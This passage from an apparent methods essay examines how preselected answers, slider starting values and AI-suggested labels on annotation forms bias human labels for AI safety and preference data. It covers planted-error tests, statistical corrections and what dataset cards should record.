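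The planted errors need to resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues copied four types of mistake that language models had made on similar tables, and people caught some types much more often than others. A test with only misspelt figures would have made the annotators look far more careful than they were. For safety labels, a developer could start with the model's past errors, such as politely worded dangerous advice that it had labelled safe.

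Planted errors require items with a clear right answer. Without expert labels, a developer can use items that many people independently label the same way. Before their main experiment, Schroeder and colleagues asked 15 people to assign themes to 19 excerpts from the New York conversations, and chose four test questions on which 13 or 14 of the 15 agreed. Annotators in the main task failed 11.6% of these checks. The same approach could supply items for planted errors, but it would leave out close comparisons, where a preset should have the most influence.

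Some annotators would choose the wrong label even without a suggestion, so the test also needs a group that sees a blank form. Schroeder and colleagues used the same 200 excerpts in every condition and let each person take part in only one. Suppose annotators accept a planted "safe" label on 30% of unsafe items, while those with a blank form label 18% of the same items safe. The suggestion then accounts for the difference of 12 percentage points, which is about one in seven of the 82% of labels that would otherwise have been correct.

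A few planted errors per person are enough to estimate a team's catch rate but not an individual's. If one annotator catches 14 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for that person's true rate runs from about 48% to 85%. Planting more errors gives a better estimate but may make annotators suspicious. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, starting with three wrong suggestions did not noticeably change how people treated the next seven. This suggests that the risk is modest, although the experiment did not test a longer run of errors.

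None of these experiments planted a wrong suggestion in a comparison of chatbot responses, and Wu swapped responses only after participants had chosen. A planted preference would be hard to score because an annotator may sincerely prefer the response most people reject. Random presets are a better test for such comparisons because they do not require a right answer.

### Signs in data already collected

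Many datasets come from a form that showed everyone the same preset. The data may still contain signs of the preset's effect, but each sign could also have another cause.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Log fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Too many answers at the starting value | People meant to give a round or middling score | Starting value, and whether the control moved |
| Untouched controls | The annotator read the item and agreed | Each change to the control, with its time |
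| Very short times | The item was short or obvious | When the item appeared and when the annotator submitted it |
| Labels shifted with a new version of the form | The items, annotators or instructions changed too | Form version for each answer |
| Different answers to a repeated item | The annotator had a change of mind or no firm view | Item, annotator, session and preset each time |

People favor round numbers, so a cluster of scores at a preset of 50 is weak evidence of a preset effect unless it is larger than the clusters at other round numbers. Suppose a slider from 0 to 100 starts at 50 and collects 10,000 scores. Most values near 25, 50 and 75 receive about 80 scores each, but 25 and 75 receive 200 each and 50 receives 900. If 50 were only as popular as 25 and 75, it would also have received 200, so the preset may explain the other 700 scores (7% of the total). Some of those may still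 be sincere ratings of "average".

Hiding the slider's numbers makes the test more convincing because people can't aim for a value they can't see. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that scores were spread smoothly between clusters at 1, 50 and 100. The handle stops at 1 and 100, which can explain those clusters. But someone who drags it to roughly the middle will often land on 48 or 53, so a cluster at 50 suggests that some people left the handle at its preset.

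PRISM's later turns can also be used to check whether the cluster at 50 comes from untouched sliders. After the first turn, participants were talking to the model they had rated highest, and their scores rose and became less varied, so sincere scores in the middle should be rarer. If the cluster at 50 is just as large in these turns, untouched sliders are the more likely cause.

Analysts should look for clusters at the preset value before rescaling each person's scores. Rescaling turns an untouched preset of 50 into −1 for someone whose scores have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 20, and into +1 for someone whose scores have an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, so the cluster disappears from the chart.

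A log of clicks and slider movements shows which answers annotators left alone, but not why. To investigate, researchers can ask other people to judge a sample of these items on a blank form, along with a sample of items where the annotator changed the preset. If the new judgements contradict, for example, 25% of the untouched answers and 10% of the changed ones, the difference suggests that some annotators left the preset in place without reading. The two samples should contain similar items, because annotators may change the preset more often on easy ones.

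Beck and colleagues suggest watching for people who accept or reject every suggestion, although they doubt that such controls would change the patterns they found. When they excluded annotators who gave the same answer on all ten tables, the results on early errors stayed much the same. This check also needs enough items, because a careful annotator could rightly leave "safe" selected throughout a small batch. If 5% of responses are unsafe, the chance of seeing none is 36% in a batch of 20 and 0.6% in a batch of 100.

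Very short rating times can identify some items that raters didn't read, since nobody can read a 500-word response in three seconds. Otherwise, timing is a poor guide. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, total time was almost unrelated to accuracy (correlation below 0.04), and people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they answered correctly or not.

In a more detailed analysis of the same data, Beck and colleagues divided annotators into four groups by speed and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI. Slower annotators were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones. A few people who left the task open during a break could hide this pattern in a simple correlation, though the researchers did not test this. Difficult tables also tend to take longer and produce more mistakes, which makes the benefit of taking care harder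 to see.

Timing may be even less useful for preferences. When participants in Wu's study failed to report a swapped choice, they wrote reasons about as long as those for genuine choices and took about as long to write them, so a time limit would not have identified these participants.

**New versions of the form.** If the share of "unsafe" labels falls on the day a new form appears, the cause may be the form or a new batch of responses that arrived the same day. A gradual rollout gives a better comparison. Suppose the share falls from 5.0% to 4.2% among annotators who switch to the new form, and from 5.1% to 4.9% among those who keep the old one. The 0.2-point drop in the second group probably has some other cause, so the form probably accounts for the other 0.6 points of the 0.8-point drop in the first. A developer can also rule out changes in the items by giving the same set to two groups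 of annotators, one using each form.

Showing annotators the same item twice can reveal a preset's effect only if the preset changes between showings. Otherwise, someone who leaves "safe" selected both times gives two identical answers and looks reliable. Suppose annotators contradict themselves on 10% of items when the preset stays the same and on 25% when it changes. If the items with a changed preset were chosen at random, the extra 15 percentage points are the preset's effect.

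According to Ghafouri and colleagues, testing stability over time requires the same person to rate the same items in different sessions, and testing for order effects requires a random order. They point out that most widely used preference datasets lack these repeated ratings. They also found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A developer therefore cannot replace these tests by screening applicants with a questionnaire.

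### Correcting the labels with a statistical model

If the preset varied and the dataset recorded it, a statistical model can estimate its effect while also accounting for differences between items and annotators. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a suitable starting point. They divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + circumstances at the time.

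An ambiguous sentence misleads almost everyone, a strict annotator is strict on every item, and a tired one makes mistakes that they would not repeat the next day. The researchers leave the effects of task design and order for future work, but a developer could add the preset as a fourth term. For a choice between A and B, the model might be

ln(odds of recording A) = item + annotator + g × preset.

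The odds are the chance of recording A divided by the chance of recording B. The preset term is +½ when the form preselects A and −½ when it preselects B, and its coefficient, g, measures the preset's effect on the log of the odds. Ignoring differences between items and annotators, if A's recorded share is 70% when A is preselected and 50% when B is, g is about 0.85. Setting the preset term to zero then predicts that A's share without a preset would be 60.4%.

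This differs from the 62.5% that Goldin and Reck's method gives because the two approaches make different assumptions. Their method divides people into those who follow the preset and those who ignore it, and the 62.5% describes only the second group. The statistical model assumes that the preset shifts everybody's odds by the same factor. Both fit the two recorded shares perfectly, so the shares can't be used to tell which is right. Giving a group a blank form can test the model's prediction directly.

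Chew and colleagues tested their framework on labels for whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and reviewed the labels and explanations two months later. The results depended on the definition of an error. Departures from the consensus label varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When the researchers instead counted labels that the annotators themselves later rejected as invalid, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 for items). These figures are rough because the study had only four annotators.

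Consensus is a risky standard when the form has a preset. If most annotators leave the preset "safe" in place on a long, dangerous response, the consensus label is "safe", and the model attributes the error to the one annotator who read to the end.

The correction fails if every annotator saw the same preset. Suppose "safe" was always preselected and 4.5% of the labels are "unsafe". The true rate could be 5% if annotators accepted the preset without reading the item on 10% of unsafe items, 6% if they did so on 25%, or 9% if they did so on 50%. All three produce the same data, so collecting more labels with the same preset would not show which is correct.

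The statistical model also can't isolate the preset's effect if the preset varied only together with something else. For example, it can't separate the form from the team if one team used the old form and another used the new one, or the suggestion from the violence if an AI's suggested label was "unsafe" only for violent content. Chew and colleagues warn of a similar problem when there are few annotators or few repeated labels, and recommend crossed designs, in which several annotators label the same items. In a crossed design for presets, every annotator sees each preset, and every item appears with each preset for different annotators.

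A developer with an old dataset can create some of this variation by collecting a few new labels on a blank form. If unsafe items are rare, a random sample will contain few errors, so the developer can find more errors with the same number of labels by oversampling items that a separate classifier considers suspicious. To estimate the overall error rate from this sample, the developer needs to record each item's chance of selection and weight the items accordingly.

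### A checklist to use before collecting data

Developers can avoid some of these problems by reviewing the form first. Draws, Rieger and colleagues, in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, presented 12 questions for this purpose at a 2021 conference on crowdsourcing. They adapted the questions from a checklist for business decisions by Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Each question concerns one bias, and several apply to presets:

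- *Groupthink*: can workers see how other people judged the item?
- *Salience*: does some information stand out for reasons that have nothing to do with the question?
- *Anchoring*: might workers focus too heavily on one reference point, such as the first thing they see?
- *Self-interest*: do workers have a reason to favour some answers, such as saving time?

None of the checklist's 12 questions mentions preselected answers or the starting position of a slider. A developer who uses the checklist for a feedback form should add a question about what the form records if the annotator changes nothing.

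Draws and colleagues tried the checklist on a task in which workers rated how strongly search results supported or opposed a position, such as whether zoos should exist. They suspected anchoring, so they measured the correlation between each worker's first rating and the average of that worker's later ratings. In a pilot with 109 workers, it was 0.31. They then removed ambiguous search results, hired more experienced workers and added seven topics. The correlation fell to 0.04, and agreement between workers rose from 0.21 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

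The redesign clearly improved agreement, but the evidence about anchoring is weaker. Workers who generally favoured one side would give similar first and later ratings even without anchoring. The second round had only 56 workers, so its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. Removing the ambiguous results also removed the items on which workers were most open to influence. Developers who need judgements of borderline content can't remove those items.

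The three researchers who tested the checklist on published work also applied it to 27 crowdsourcing papers from 2018 to 2020. They judged that anchoring could have affected 81% of the studies and salience 93%. Only eight papers discussed any such bias, even partly. The researchers marked a bias whenever they had good reason to think it might have played a part, so the percentages don't measure how often these biases occurred.

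Draws and colleagues recommend deciding before data collection how large an effect would be a problem. They also warn that a statistically non-significant result does not prove there is no bias. An experiment with 200 judgements per group could easily miss a default effect of five percentage points, and its developer might wrongly conclude that the form was safe.

### What a dataset card should record

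A dataset card, or datasheet, is a document that explains who made a dataset, how and for what purpose. Draws and colleagues suggest adding their checklist as a separate section. For a dataset collected through a feedback form, the card should also include:

- **Screenshots** of every screen before the annotator has touched anything, on both phones and computers if annotators used both. A screenshot of a completed form does not show where the sliders started.
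- **Presets**, including preselected answers, empty boxes, starting values, sample text and suggested labels, with the name and version of the model that suggested them.
- **Order rules** for the responses, answer options, questions and items. "Random" is not specific enough, because the software may have shuffled once for everyone or separately for each annotator.
- **Versions** of the form and instructions, with the date and content of each change.
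- **Missing answers**, including which questions were compulsory and what the software stored when an annotator skipped one.
- **Tests** of the form, including those that found no effect, with the number of judgements in each group.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* includes screenshots of the interface for the first turn, later turns and detailed feedback, and other researchers can check its raw scores for untouched sliders. Datasets that keep only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response allow almost none of these checks.

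The card describes the form as a whole, but most of the checks need details of each answer. Full click logs could reveal an individual annotator's working habits, so a developer may not want to publish them. A few fields are enough for most purposes: pseudonymous codes for the annotator and item, the form version, the preset and order shown, whether the annotator changed the preset, and how many seconds the annotator took to submit.
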